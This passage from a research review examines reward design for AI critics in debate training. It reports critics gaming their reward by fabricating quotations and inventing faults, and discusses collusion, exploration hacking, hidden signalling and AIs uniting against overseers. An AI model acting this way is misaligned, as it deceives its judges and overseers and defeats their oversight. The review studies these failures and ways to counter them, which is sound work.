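Using fewer checks matters more for computer programs, because nobody can test a program on every possible input. The validator runs the program and a reference solution on the input the critic proposes, and counts any difference in their outputs as a fault. The researchers generated the reference solutions with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, one of the two models they also trained as answerers, and kept only those that passed the dataset's original tests.

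Training against a rewarded critic raised the average scores of two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on several standard programming benchmarks. The version without instruction training rose from 50.8 to 53.2, compared with 52.3 for AceCoder-Rule, which runs a fixed set of tests on every program. The instruction-trained version rose from 55.1 to 56.6, compared with 55.9 for AceCoder-Rule. Replacing the reference solutions with ones written by GPT-4o gave 56.5, so the gain doesn't seem to depend on the answerer and the references coming from the same family of models.

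RLAC ran 192,000 tests in training, and AceCoder-Rule ran about 7.86 million. Most of that difference comes from the number of problems, since RLAC trained on 2,000 and AceCoder-Rule on about 22,000. RLAC ran roughly 96 tests per problem, compared with 357 for AceCoder-Rule, so the critic reduced testing per problem by a factor of nearly four, while the totals differ by a factor of 41. RLAC still did slightly better with about a tenth of the problems, but the study doesn't show how AceCoder-Rule would have done with the same 2,000.

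These experiments address a different question from those with a persuadable judge, because both RLAC and FactTune-FS reward answers based on real fact checks. The policy therefore has little opportunity to win by persuasion, with or without a critic. RLAC shows that a rewarded critic can direct a reliable validator to likely errors, but not that a critic can compensate for an unreliable validator. When the researchers replaced the validator's results with random labels, FactScore for Qwen3-4B fell to 0.607, slightly below the untrained model's 0.619.

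### Does the critic have to be trained?

RLAC and Kenton and colleagues both conclude that the critic should train alongside the answerer, while Arcadia Alignment found that selecting the strongest critiques had no measurable benefit overall. The disagreement matters to developers partly because freezing the critic saves compute.

The evidence from DeepMind is thin. Kenton and colleagues report that preliminary runs with frozen critics did no better than plain RLAIF, and sometimes worse, and infer that co-training is essential. They give no figures for these runs. Their comparison also confounds co-training with weight sharing, because the frozen critics were separate models, while the co-trained critic shared its weights with the answerer. A policy that practises finding errors might get better at avoiding them, whether or not its opponent adapts. A run with a co-trained critic that had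 its own weights could separate these two effects.

*RLAC* does use separate weights, and it has the most detailed comparison. The figures are for eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-4B.

| Critic | True facts | False facts | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 19.6 | 12.1 | 0.619 |
| Frozen | 17.8 | 3.8 | 0.825 |
| Co-trained | 21.6 | 4.8 | 0.817 |

The answerer trained against the frozen critic scored slightly higher on FactScore than the one trained against the co-trained critic, though the difference is smaller than the normal variation between runs. The first answerer removed most of its false facts but also stated fewer true ones than before training. The second removed nearly as many false facts and added two true ones. A reader who wants a full biography would prefer the second answerer, and one who mainly wants to avoid errors might choose the first.

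The critics' accuracy is a stronger argument for co-training. Late in training, about 19% of the errors proposed by the frozen critic passed the validator's check, compared with about 40% of those proposed by the co-trained critic. About 18% of the facts in the frozen critic's biographies were false, so it did little better than picking facts at random. The proportion of false facts was almost the same in the co-trained critic's biographies.

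The programming runs show the same trend. The share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the co-trained critic's stayed above 39%. The researchers found that the frozen critic's tests had become minor variations on earlier ones, which the answerer could pass without fixing its other mistakes. Better programs have fewer bugs to expose, but that can't be the main reason for the drop, because the programs improved less with the frozen critic than with the co-trained one.

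The effect on the finished programs was much smaller. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems, the answerer solved 91.5% before training, 92.1% after training against the frozen critic and 93.3% after training against the co-trained one. The last two results differ by only two problems. RLAC with a co-trained critic and GPT-4o's reference solutions also scored 92.1%, so changing the references made as much difference on this benchmark as freezing the critic.

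Arcadia Alignment's result is compatible with all this because best-of-N selection never changes the answerer's weights, so the answerer cannot learn what an ordinary critic overlooks. The experiment shows that an ordinary critic can be good enough for the answers a model gives before training, but RLAC shows that such a critic becomes less useful as the answerer adapts to it. A frozen critic could therefore be enough for a short training run but not for a long one.

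The frozen critic in RLAC was an untrained model, so it was less skilled than the co-trained critic as well as unable to adapt. A developer could instead train a critic before freezing it, or periodically replace a frozen critic with an updated one, but none of these studies tested either compromise. Where a validator is available, the developer can also track how often it confirms the critic's objections. Once that rate is no higher than the rate of errors in the answers, the critic is no help in finding errors.

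A critic can also train against an opponent other than the answerer. In *SPC* (2025), a "sneaky generator" rewrites one step of a solution to a reasoning problem so that it contains a subtle error. If the critic catches the error, the critic gets +1 and the generator gets −1. If the critic misses it, the rewards are reversed. Both models improve over repeated rounds. The game is zero-sum, but the generator learns to make convincing mistakes, so the training produces a better critic and not a better answerer. A training run like RLAC's could then start with this already trained critic, although the errors a model plants on purpose may differ from the ones an answerer makes by accident.

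## How do critics win without finding real errors?

A zero-sum critic earns the same reward for getting a right answer rejected as for getting a wrong one rejected. Training therefore reinforces anything in a critique that lowers the judge's score, including invented faults, trivial complaints and mere emphasis. This form of reward hacking is called critic gaming. It appeared in both projects that trained a critic against a judge model, the DeepMind experiments and the Propose-Critique-Decide runs.

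### Why false objections pay

Suppose the answerer has solved a problem correctly and all eight of the judge's votes would favour the answer. A critic that confirms the answer gets no reward. If it instead complains that the problem doesn't specify whether *x* is a real number, and this changes one vote, it gets a reward of 0.125. The majority still favours the answerer, but an algorithm that compares several critiques of the same answer will reinforce the complaint because it earned more than honest agreement.

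At its peak, the answerer in the DeepMind experiments was right on about three quarters of the validation problems, so most of its answers contained no wrong result for the critic to expose. As the answerer improves, more of the critic's training consists of attacking correct answers.

The order of moves also helps the critic. It reads the answer before it writes, so it can pick the passage that looks weakest, while the answerer has to prepare for every objection in advance. Kenton and colleagues think this gives the critic a clear advantage, at least with their current judge. In the two-move game the critic also moves last, so nobody can correct a misquotation before the judge votes.

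### What the critics learned

Kenton and colleagues tried two prompts for the critic. The default prompt cast it as an "Honest Broker" whose first duty was to the truth. This prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions and described misleading the judge as a failure in its role. The other prompt told the critic to give the strongest possible evidence against the solution. If the critic found no error, it was to point the judge to the part most worth checking rather than admit it had found none.

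Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right. Late in training it rarely did, and it behaved the same way under both prompts. The reward had overridden the instruction to be honest. The critic had settled on two strategies. One was to point out steps that the answerer really had skipped or claims it had not justified, which the judge found convincing. The other was to nitpick the problem's wording, for example by asking whether the numbers should be real or complex, which sometimes won a few votes but seldom a majority.

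In one transcript, from about 60% of the way through training, the critic's bluff failed. The problem asked for every *x* that makes log₂ x, 1 + log₄ x and log₈ 4x consecutive terms of a geometric sequence, in which each term is the previous one multiplied by a fixed ratio. The answerer correctly found 64 and 1/4. It checked *x* = 1 separately and ruled it out, since the terms would be 0, 1 and 2/3. The critic called this check contradictory and claimed that the solution had not shown 64 and 1/4 to be the only values. The judge reworked the algebra and accepted the answer. The critic missed a more plausible quibble, which is that the terms for *x* = 1/4 are −2, 0 and 0, and some textbooks don't allow a ratio of zero.

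DeepMind's weakened judge was much easier to persuade. The critic mostly bluffed against it, routinely making up quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the answerer had misread the problem, with bold type and capitals for emphasis. The critic's valid objections were nearly all about copying mistakes. The standard instructions for judging a critique already warned that the critic would look for flaws even in correct solutions, and told the judge to ignore persuasive language.

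The critic used emphatic language with the ordinary judge too, especially when it could write up to 150 words. Kenton and colleagues describe critiques that demanded rejection because of some catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. In the preliminary runs without a length limit, the critiques grew much longer. Kenton and colleagues attribute the critic's near-total success in those runs to the judge's verbosity bias, a tendency to favour longer texts.

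In the Propose-Critique-Decide runs, the critic learned to harshly condemn every solution. It would repeat that a solution was incomplete and fell short of a full proof, without identifying a mistake. In the four-turn version, the critic sometimes agreed in its first critique that the solution looked correct, then declared it wrong in its closing statement. The answerer's only reply came between the two, before there was anything to rebut.

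The prompts in those runs also included an instruction to seek the truth, so this is a second case in which the reward outweighed an instruction. The behaviour developed with both judges, though more slowly with the stronger one. The critic could also write more than DeepMind's, up to 768 tokens per statement, but the two projects differ in too many other ways to tell how much the extra length contributed.

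The team behind the runs attributes the critic's behaviour more to the rules of the game than to the particular models. The critic gains from every rejection and never from honesty, and it spoke last in both versions. The team expects similar behaviour with other models and tasks if the rules stay the same.

### Does the critic have to be honest?

One view is that a dishonest critic is acceptable because the developer discards its critiques after training. Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as forcefully as possible whether or not the client is guilty. On this view, the critic's advantage can even be useful, because it forces the answerer to write an overwhelmingly convincing solution from the start.

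In the Propose-Critique-Decide runs, the answers improved while the judge rejected more and more correct ones. When Kenton and colleagues told the critic to mislead a weakened judge, the critic kept inventing arithmetic errors and the judge believed many of them, but the answers still improved.

The opposing argument is that the judge's scores are the answerer's only source of information, and a critic that can get anything rejected removes that information. A simple model shows where the line falls. Suppose a correct answer scores *c* after the best honest criticism, and a wrong answer scores *w*, a lower number, after a critique that exposes its error. The critic can also bluff, which brings any answer down to a score of *b*. It will use whichever critique leaves the lower score, so the gap between the two answers is

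min(c, b) − min(w, b)

Suppose honest criticism lowers a correct answer's score to c = 0.50 and a wrong answer's score to w = 0.25. If a bluff lowers scores only to 0.60, the critic does better with honest criticism, and the gap between the two answers is 0.25. If a bluff lowers them to 0.35, the critic bluffs against the correct answer but still exposes the error in the wrong one, and the gap shrinks to 0.10. If a bluff lowers every score to 0.20, the critic has no reason to look for errors, and the gap is zero.

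Lying is therefore tolerable as long as exposing a real error damages an answer more than bluffing does. That condition seems to have held for DeepMind's ordinary judge when critiques were short, since nitpicks rarely won a majority. It apparently failed in the preliminary runs without a length limit, since accuracy collapsed. In the model, a developer who watches only the answerer's accuracy would get little warning, because the answers keep improving until bluffs become as effective as real objections.

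Kenton and colleagues call the content of the critiques perhaps the most pressing limitation of their work and admit that their critic did not live up to the ideal of the attorney. The comparison is also too favourable to the critic, because a real attorney may argue for a guilty client but may not fabricate evidence, and the rules of the game do not forbid fabrication.

Even if the answers improve, two other problems remain. The first is that the critic shares its weights with the policy that writes the answers. Kenton and colleagues hope that debate will prevent what they call emergent misalignment, in which a model that earns rewards by cheating on some tasks becomes more willing to cheat in general. But in their set-up, the policy that writes the answers also earns rewards for fabricating quotations when it plays the critic. Discarding the critiques doesn't undo their effect on the weights.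 Training might teach the model to lie only when its prompt tells it to criticise, or the habit might spread to other tasks. Neither project tested this. A critic with separate weights would avoid the risk.

The other problem arises if the developer uses the critic after training. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a developer could sometimes run the whole debate in deployment to catch bad behaviour. The judge's verdict matters for that purpose, and a critic that attacks every answer would cause many false alarms.

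### Limiting the length of critiques

Word limits are the remedy with the most direct evidence. Kenton and colleagues limited the visible critique to 50, 100 or 150 words but did not limit the critic's private reasoning. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the game, but the answerer's accuracy stayed stable. Their comparison with unlimited critiques comes from preliminary runs, and they give no figures for it. They still conclude that a critic will probably learn to game the judge unless the developer restricts the players.

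A word limit counters verbosity bias and makes it harder for a critic to raise more complaints than the judge can check. It doesn't prevent false claims, because a fabricated quotation fits easily into 50 words. The critic that made up quotations against the weakened judge was already under a word limit.

The word limit also applies to sound objections. Some fit within it, such as the DeepMind critic's point that an equation had too few real roots, which took fewer than 100 words. Other errors take a page of algebra to demonstrate. A critic with 100 words can only assert that such an error exists, and the judge can't distinguish that assertion from a bluff. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this drawback but did not measure how many sound objections the limits suppressed. If there were many, the answerer would learn that subtle errors usually go unpenalized.

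In Irving and colleagues' debate game, statements also had to be short, but players could spread a long argument over several of them. A single critique has to fit its whole argument within the word limit. A stronger judge, which Kenton and colleagues name as one alternative to word limits, might make longer critiques safe.

### Taking away the last word

Letting the answerer reply to the critic allows it to expose a bluff before the judge votes, and this helped when DeepMind tested it with the weakened judge. In one transcript from that test, the answerer correctly solved a problem with two conditions, y = ¾x and xʸ = yˣ. The critic named no error but urged the judge to look carefully at a passage that used calculus to analyse the function ln t / t. The answerer replied that the derivative was standard and the conclusion followed, and the judge accepted the solution. The passage did not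 affect the result, which the answerer had obtained by substituting one condition into the other.

Letting the answerer reply did not make either player more honest. The critic still bluffed, and the answerer learned to respond with bold type, capitals and accusations of its own. But the weakened judge paid more attention to the mathematics than when it read only the critique. Kenton and colleagues see this as tentative good news about longer debates, though they admit they had hoped both players would behave better. The answerer's accusations raise the same concern about shared weights as the critic's bluffs, because training rewards the policy for a persuasive reply whether or not its answer was right.

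DeepMind's version of the debate ended with the answerer's reply, but in the four-turn Propose-Critique-Decide runs the critic spoke again afterwards, and its late reversals depended on that final turn. Who speaks last may therefore matter more than whether the answerer gets a reply, although no experiment has changed only the order of turns.

Propose-Critique-Decide suggests simultaneous closing statements, in which both players write their last turn without seeing the other's, but it reports no test of this. The critic could no longer adapt its final attack to the answerer's final defence, but it could still save a new accusation for its closing statement, when the answerer could not respond. Preventing that would probably take a second rule barring new objections at that stage, and someone would have to enforce it. The critic would also keep the advantage of reading the answer first, which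 no protocol can remove without removing the critique.

### Fining false alarms

The team also suggests penalizing the critic heavily whenever the answerer can show that a critique is spurious. This too is untested, but its effect on the critic's best policy can be calculated.

Suppose the critic can stay silent and earn nothing. If it objects, it gains *g* when the objection is true and pays a fine *f* when it is false. Let *p* be the probability that the answer really contains the error, given everything the critic knows. Objecting then earns, on average,

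p·g − (1 − p)·f

This is greater than zero only when

p > f / (g + f)

Without a penalty for false objections, the critic should object to everything, as the trained critics did. If the penalty equals the reward for a correct objection, the critic should object only when an error is more likely than not. If the penalty is three times the reward, it should object only when it is more than 75% sure there is an error.

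A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed errors. If the critic assigns a 40% chance to an error and the threshold is 50%, it reports nothing, and a wrong answer may pass. The developer can set the fine based on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If a missed error does four times as much harm as a false alarm, the fine should be a quarter of the gain, which puts the threshold at 20%.

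A penalty would also make the critic's silence informative. If the critic objects only when its confidence is above a known threshold, the judge gets some evidence from whether it objects, even before reading the critique.

All this assumes that someone can tell true objections from false ones. Suppose a check catches only a share *d* of false objections, and the rest earn the critic the full gain. As long as the check never fines a true objection, the threshold becomes

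1 − g / (d·(g + f))

or zero if this number is negative. The table shows how sure the critic must be before objecting pays, for a gain of 1.

| Fine | Check catches every false objection | Catches 80% | Catches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1/3 | 25% | 6% | 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 38% | 0% |
| 3 | 75% | 69% | 50% |

If a check misses half of all false objections, a fine equal to the gain has no effect, and the critic should still object every time. A larger fine makes the critic object less often, but it can also deter true objections if the check sometimes fines them by mistake. With a fine three times the gain, the critic should stay silent even when it is certain of an error if the check would wrongly fine more than a quarter of true objections. This could easily happen if the same persuadable judge decided which critiques were spurious, because the answerer would then have a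 reason to argue that every critique was.

The critic must also be able to estimate *p*. In an encouraging side experiment at DeepMind, Kenton and colleagues used the known answers to train the critic to say whether a solution was right, and it learned to do so reasonably well on new problems. The critic had the ability to judge solutions, but the zero-sum reward gave it no reason to admit that one was right. The closest they came to letting the players avoid competing was in preliminary runs that permitted draws, which did no better than plain RLAIF. They report neither the figures nor the payoff for a draw, so the result reveals little about fines.

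### Checking that the fault exists

A validator solves the problem where one is available. In *RLAC*, wrong guesses carried no penalty, so the critic did best by always naming the fault it thought most likely, but the validator rejected the wrong guesses before they could do harm. Debates without a full validator could still use a simple program to search an answer for the words a critic claims to quote. This would have caught the fabricated quotations at DeepMind, but it couldn't assess objections to an answer's reasoning.

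For objections of that kind, a developer can train a second model to check the critic. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, did this at the Chinese company DeepSeek for mathematical proofs, which have no final number to compare with an answer key. They trained a verifier, a model that reads a proof, lists any faults and gives a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omissions, or 0 for a fatally flawed one. Mathematicians had scored the same proofs. If the expert's score was *s* and the verifier's was *s′*, the verifier's reward was

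1 − |s′ − s|

This reward is not zero-sum, because the verifier gains by agreeing with the expert's score, not by giving a low one, but it still left room for invented faults. Suppose an expert gave a proof 0.5 because it omitted a case. A verifier that overlooked the omission, objected to a correct step and also gave 0.5 would earn the full reward, because the formula doesn't depend on which faults the verifier lists.

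Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the verifier's analyses as well, and used those grades to train a meta-verifier, which checks whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so a correct score backed by invented faults could receive no reward. On proofs held back for validation, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier predicted the experts' scores as accurately as before.

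The meta-verifier supplied those quality figures, and its grades had also been part of the reward. Some of the rise could therefore come from analyses that get higher grades from the meta-verifier without being better, just as an answerer's reward can rise because its judge wrongly accepts its answers. Fresh expert grades of the analyses would settle this. Some indirect reassurance comes from the last two rounds of training, when Shao and colleagues replaced human scoring of new proofs with an automatic procedure. The verifier analysed each proof many times, and a reported fault counted only if most of several meta-verifications confirmed it. The researchers say that quality checks found good agreement with the experts, but they give no figures.

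A developer could apply this method to a zero-sum critic by multiplying the critic's reward by the meta-verifier's grade. Suppose the judge would give an empty critique of a correct answer 0.95 and an accurate one 0.50. If the meta-verifier graded them 0.1 and 0.9, the rewards would become 0.095 and 0.45, and training would favour the accurate critique. Neither DeepMind nor Propose-Critique-Decide has tested this. The test would be harder than DeepSeek's, where the verifier had to match expert scores and so gained nothing by condemning a good proof. A zero-sum critic would still gain from every rejection, so it would have a strong incentive to find false objections that both the judge and the meta-verifier accept.

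## Can the answerer and the critic collude?

The trained critics described so far attacked too much. A critic can also attack too little, leaving the judge to miss a real error. Collusion means that the answerer and the critic behave in a way that serves both, or a goal they share, and misleads the judge. In deliberate collusion, both roles might share the goal of getting faulty code approved, so the critic deliberately withholds an objection that would succeed. In tacit non-competition, neither role has such a goal, but the critic never learns to attack, perhaps because earlier training made the model agreeable. In both cases the judge sees a wrong answer with no serious objection, but further training can correct an agreeable habit more easily than a goal that the model acts to protect.

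### What silence costs the critic

In the earlier worked example, the wrong answer scored 0.75 on its own and 0.25 after a critique that exposed its mistake. Suppose the score stays at 0.75 if the critic produces no critique.

| Critic's choice | Answerer's reward | Critic's reward, constant-sum | Critic's reward if acceptance pays both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Expose the mistake | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

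Under the constant-sum rule, a critic that stays silent about a mistake lowers its own reward by 0.50. The answerer gains that amount but cannot share it. If both players were rewarded when the judge accepted the answer, each would receive 0.75 when the critic stayed silent, and both would score higher if the judge did not learn of the mistake.

Trading favours across questions doesn't help either. If the critic spares the answerer on one question in return for an easy win on the next, the rewards for the two questions still add up to 2, so any gain for one player is a loss for the other. Irving and colleagues make the same point about agents that remember past debates. In a repeated zero-sum game, a player does at least as well by treating each game separately.

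The constant-sum rule also discourages the two players from tacitly avoiding competition, even if the critic never reasons about its rewards. Suppose the policy writes four critiques of the wrong answer, and only one exposes the mistake. The rewards are 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.75, with an average of 0.375. The useful critique has an advantage of +0.375 and the others −0.125 each, so training makes critiques that expose the mistake more common. If both players were rewarded when the wrong answer was accepted, the signs would reverse, and training would discourage the only useful critique.

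This protection could be weaker in practice if the rewards aren't constant-sum, the answerer and critic share weights, either has goals outside the game, or there are objections the critic never tries.

### Rewards that both players can share

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warns that without zero-sum rewards, debaters may follow the rule "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me". It gives two examples of reward schemes that could cause this. One rewards both debaters if both answers seem good, and the other penalises both if the debate is inconclusive.

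Penalizing both players when the judge can't decide can lead a critic to stay silent about a real fault that is hard to explain. Suppose the critic scores 1 if the judge rejects the answer and 0 if the judge accepts it. If the critic says nothing, the judge accepts the answer 75% of the time and rejects it otherwise. If the critic raises the fault, the judge accepts the answer 60% of the time, rejects it 30% of the time and can't decide in the remaining 10%. If each player scores 0.50 for an undecided debate, the critic averages 0.35 by raising the fault and 0.25 by staying silent. If each player instead scores −1 for an undecided debate, the critic averages only 0.20 by raising the fault, so it does better by staying silent.

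A bonus for agreement has a similar effect. Suppose each player gets an extra *b* when the critic endorses the answer. In the worked example, the critic gets 0.25 + *b* for endorsing the wrong answer and 0.75 for exposing it, so it does better by endorsing only if the bonus exceeds 0.50. But if exposing a subtler fault lowers the judge's score only from 0.75 to 0.65, the bonus need only exceed 0.10. As the bonus grows, the critic therefore first stops raising the objections that the judge finds hardest to follow.

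Developers may still want the answerer and critic to share some interests. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) shows that making debaters compete can be worse for learning than having them cooperate, and a partly shared reward might also discourage false objections. The risk of collusion depends on which behavior the shared part of the reward reinforces.

The length and format penalties in DeepMind's runs show that a reward can depart from a constant sum without making deception pay. If a critic loses an amount *l* for exceeding its word limit, the two rewards add up to

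J + (1 − J − l) = 1 − l

The judge's score J cancels out of the players' combined reward, so they can increase that total only by keeping to the word limit, not by misleading the judge. A critic that exposed the mistake but lost 0.05 for length would still earn 0.70, compared with 0.25 for staying silent. Silence would earn more only if the penalty for an overlong explanation exceeded 0.50. The judge would then miss a valid objection, but the critic would still score higher if the judge rejected the answer. The format penalty applies whether a player's claims are true or false, so it doesn't favour deception either.

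Irving and colleagues also consider a more drastic possibility, in which a capable agent exploits a flaw in the debate software so that both players win forever. The game would then no longer be zero-sum in practice. The opponent could win the current debate by reporting the attempt, but it would do so only if it preferred that to winning every future debate.

### One model in both roles

When one policy plays both roles, it may seem to have no reason to compete, because its two rewards always add up to 1. But training doesn't use the sum. It credits each text with the reward of the role that wrote it. If *m* is the judge's average score, the update from one exchange about a question *q* is proportional to

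(J − m) ∇ log π(a | q) + (m − J) ∇ log π(c | q, a)

The first term changes the probability of the answer *a*, and the second changes the probability of the critique *c*. The second factor is *m* − *J* because the critic earns 1 − *J* and its average is 1 − *m*, so the two factors always have opposite signs. If *m* is 0.50 and a critique lowers the wrong answer's score to 0.25, the answer gets −0.25 and the critique gets +0.25. If the critic stays silent and the score is 0.75, the answer gets +0.25 and the silence gets −0.25. Training therefore pushes the same weights toward answers that withstand criticism under one prompt, and toward criticism that lowers answers' scores under the other.

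If the developer credited both texts with the total instead, every exchange would earn 1, which would also be the average, so every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing. Crediting both texts with the answerer's reward would be worse, because silence would get +0.25 and training would teach the critic to help the answerer.

Kenton and colleagues avoid both mistakes by training each role only on its own texts and rewards, so the answerer's success does not reward the critic for a lenient critique.

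Shared weights still carry some risks. What the policy learns in one role can affect the other, so an answerer that learns to sound certain might become a less suspicious critic. The two roles may also share blind spots, so a policy that gets a problem wrong because it misunderstands a theorem may overlook the same error as a critic, even though it is trying to win. If the policy has a hidden goal, both roles have it, and they might arrive at the same plan without communicating.

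Sharing could also make deception harder. Irving and colleagues suggest letting each player see the other's activations (the numbers inside the network) from earlier turns, which they argue would make intentional lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. DeepMind's players had no such access and couldn't read each other's private reasoning.

### Goals outside the game

All these calculations assume that a player cares only about its reward. Christiano (2022) accepts in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that training a model on a reward doesn't generally make it want to maximise that reward. The model might care more about how training changes it.

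Suppose a policy writes code with a hidden weakness and has a preference for continuing to do so. If it points out the weakness when it plays the critic, training will make the weakness rarer in its own answers. Staying silent reduces its reward by 0.50 but protects the behaviour, so it will stay silent if its preference for keeping the behaviour outweighs the lost reward. The rewards are still constant-sum, but the game as a whole is not, because both roles favour preserving the behaviour.

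Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show that a debater can sometimes pursue another goal without giving up its chance of winning. They describe its combined objective as

U = Φ + λΨ

where Φ measures success at the task, such as winning the debate, Ψ measures success at a hidden goal, and λ is the weight on the hidden goal. The debater looks for ways to increase Ψ while keeping Φ above an acceptable level.

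Their example is a debate about a long computation. In each round, one debater states the probability that the next step will produce a 1. A cross-examiner can challenge this probability, but the debater loses only if the verifier's own estimate differs from it by at least a set tolerance. For a computation that isn't very sensitive to small errors, this tolerance can be 1/600. The debater can reveal information about an unrelated fact by shifting its stated probabilities up or down within the tolerance. The amount of information grows with the square of the shift and can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose that the cross-examiner also look for discrepancies that persist over several rounds, which would leave less room for such signals but give the verifier more work.

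This is a theoretical result about one debater, but it also shows a limit on what a constant-sum reward can do about collusion. Training responds only to differences in reward, so it discourages a shared goal if pursuing it lowers one player's reward, but not if both players can pursue it without changing the verdict.

### Objections the critic never tries

Training can reinforce an objection only after the critic has made it. If every sampled critique approves the wrong answer, each earns a reward of 0.25 and has an advantage of zero, so training does not move the critic toward the objection that could have earned 0.75.

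If the policy writes the winning objection with probability *u*, the chance that it appears at least once among *n* critiques is

1 − (1 − u)ⁿ

With eight critiques, the chance is 57% if *u* is 0.1 but only 0.8% if *u* is 0.001. The objection may be rare because the fault is hard to find, or because the critic has lost the ability to expose a certain kind of lie, as in the training cycles described earlier.

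A model that was exploration hacking would keep the objection rare on purpose. Because training samples the model's outputs at random, the model would have to keep the objection's probability close to zero throughout training. An objection with a one-in-a-thousand chance would appear about ten times in ten thousand critiques, and each time it would earn much more reward than the alternatives.

A critic that withholds a winning objection always gives up reward, so the exploration guarantee that Buhl and colleagues want would also be evidence against this kind of collusion. The guarantee wouldn't rule out collusion that gives up no reward, such as hidden signals within the verifier's tolerance.

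### What the training runs show

DeepMind's critic conceded often early in training but rarely later, which is evidence against the simplest form of tacit non-competition, in which a critic that starts out conceding continues to do so. It is weaker evidence about whether the critic reported the errors it detected. Many of the early concessions were probably correct, because the policy could already solve well over half of the problems. A critic that objects to every answer can still object to the wording of a problem while ignoring a fatal mistake in the solution.

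The RLAC experiments provide better evidence on collusion. Even late in training, the co-trained critic found false facts in biographies at more than twice the rate of random guessing, which a critic that was avoiding real errors would not have done.

None of the training experiments described so far tested for collusion directly. The closest was the DeepMind run that prompted both players to mislead the judge. Since the critic's prompt told it to defend wrong answers, the two prompts amounted to an instruction to collude. Early on, misaligned critics sometimes accepted obviously flawed mathematics, but the answerer still learned to ignore its prompt. A goal acquired in earlier training might be harder to remove than an instruction.

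A more direct test would first train two players to collude by rewarding both when the judge accepts a wrong answer, then switch to a constant-sum reward and measure how often the critic exposes deliberately planted errors. DeepMind found that the policy can learn to recognise wrong solutions when known answers determine its reward, so researchers could also compare the critic with the same model trained that way. If the critic often ignored errors that the model could identify under that reward, it would be withholding criticism.

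In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues concede that models that were already somewhat misaligned "could easily collude" to fool the judge. Their case against collusion depends on starting with models that aren't misaligned enough to do this, which they then try to train in a way that "locally precludes collusion". In the worked example, a critic that sometimes exposes mistakes gets more reward when it does so more often, so small training updates lead away from collusion. This doesn't show that training would end collusion that already exists, because a colluding critic might never try the objection that would get it more reward.

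A developer who relies on this argument therefore has to check the starting models. The answerer's training reward can't provide that check, because it rises both when the answers improve and when a critic stays silent about errors. For developers who want to use debate to catch bad behaviour in deployment, Kenton and colleagues recommend training the models on debate first.

### The judge as a common opponent

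The players might also decide that their real opponent is the judge, or the developer who set up the game. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) discusses a version of this worry from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, that powerful AI systems with different goals might cooperate well enough to act as a single system. People could then have no check on any of the systems, even if the systems kept each other in check.

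*A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* argues that even AIs with opposing aims would join forces against their overseers. The usual explanations are that such AIs could rely on each other to reason the same way, or could build trust by inspecting each other's code. Both are plausible, according to the essay, but its argument doesn't need them. In a debate, the players compete over one unit of reward per question. If fooling the judge could give both of them something much more valuable, such as control over their own training, that competition might not stop them from colluding.

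Christiano replies that most realistic proposals don't have to rely on AIs' incentives. Developers can use training to select systems that compete, for example by searching until they find one that raises compelling objections to another system's proposals. A critic that withholds objections to help the answerer gets less reward than one that raises them, so training selects against it, however much it might have gained from an alliance. On his account, Yudkowsky's argument requires both that AIs would cooperate and that the behaviour developers can verify and select for would fail as a check on them. Christiano also doubts that early AIs will cooperate by reading each other's code, because the systems will probably be too messy to understand except by observing their behaviour.

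Christiano's reply is convincing only if the critic sometimes makes the right objection and the judge can recognise it, since training cannot otherwise select for such objections. He also acknowledges that a sufficiently capable model could have almost any motive and still perform well in training, because doing so preserves its influence. Such a model could be a fierce critic during training and collude afterwards. That would matter less to a developer who discards the critic after training than to one who relies on debates to catch bad behaviour in deployment.

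## How do cooperative critics and self-critique compare?

A zero-sum critic is rewarded for every rejection, so it has an incentive to invent faults. A developer can remove that incentive by rewarding the critic for something else, but the alternatives also have side effects. The table shows the critic's reward in four situations under five reward schemes.

| Reward | Finds a real error | Misses a real error | Invents an error in a correct answer | Leaves a correct answer alone |
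|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum, with a judge | High if the judge follows the objection | Low, unless the judge spots the error unaided | High if the judge believes it | Low |
| Zero-sum, with a validator | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Better revision | High if the answerer can fix the error | Low | Low if the answerer spoils its answer | Between 0 and 1, depending on the version |
| Correct verdict | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
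| Critique that readers prefer | High if the reader recognises the error | Low if the reader knows about the error | High unless the reader checks it | Depends on the reader |

Only the reward for a correct verdict reliably gives a critic full credit for leaving a correct answer alone and none for inventing an error. But it requires knowing which answers are correct, and a developer who knows that can usually train the answerer directly with RLVR.

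Cooperative critics also tend to be used differently after training. In debate training, the developer can discard the zero-sum critic and keep an answerer that has learned to withstand its criticism, so an accuracy gain measures how much the answerer has learned. Most cooperative systems train the critic while the answerer's weights stay fixed, then use the critic to help the answerer revise. An accuracy gain there measures how much a critique improves an answer.

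### Rewarding a better revision

In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a critic of computer programs with a method called CTRL. The answerer writes a program, the critic comments on it, and the answerer writes a new version. The critic earns 1 if the new version passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. Because the reward depends only on the tests, the critic gains nothing by sounding convincing, and it loses the reward if it invents a fault and the answerer breaks a working program trying to fix it.

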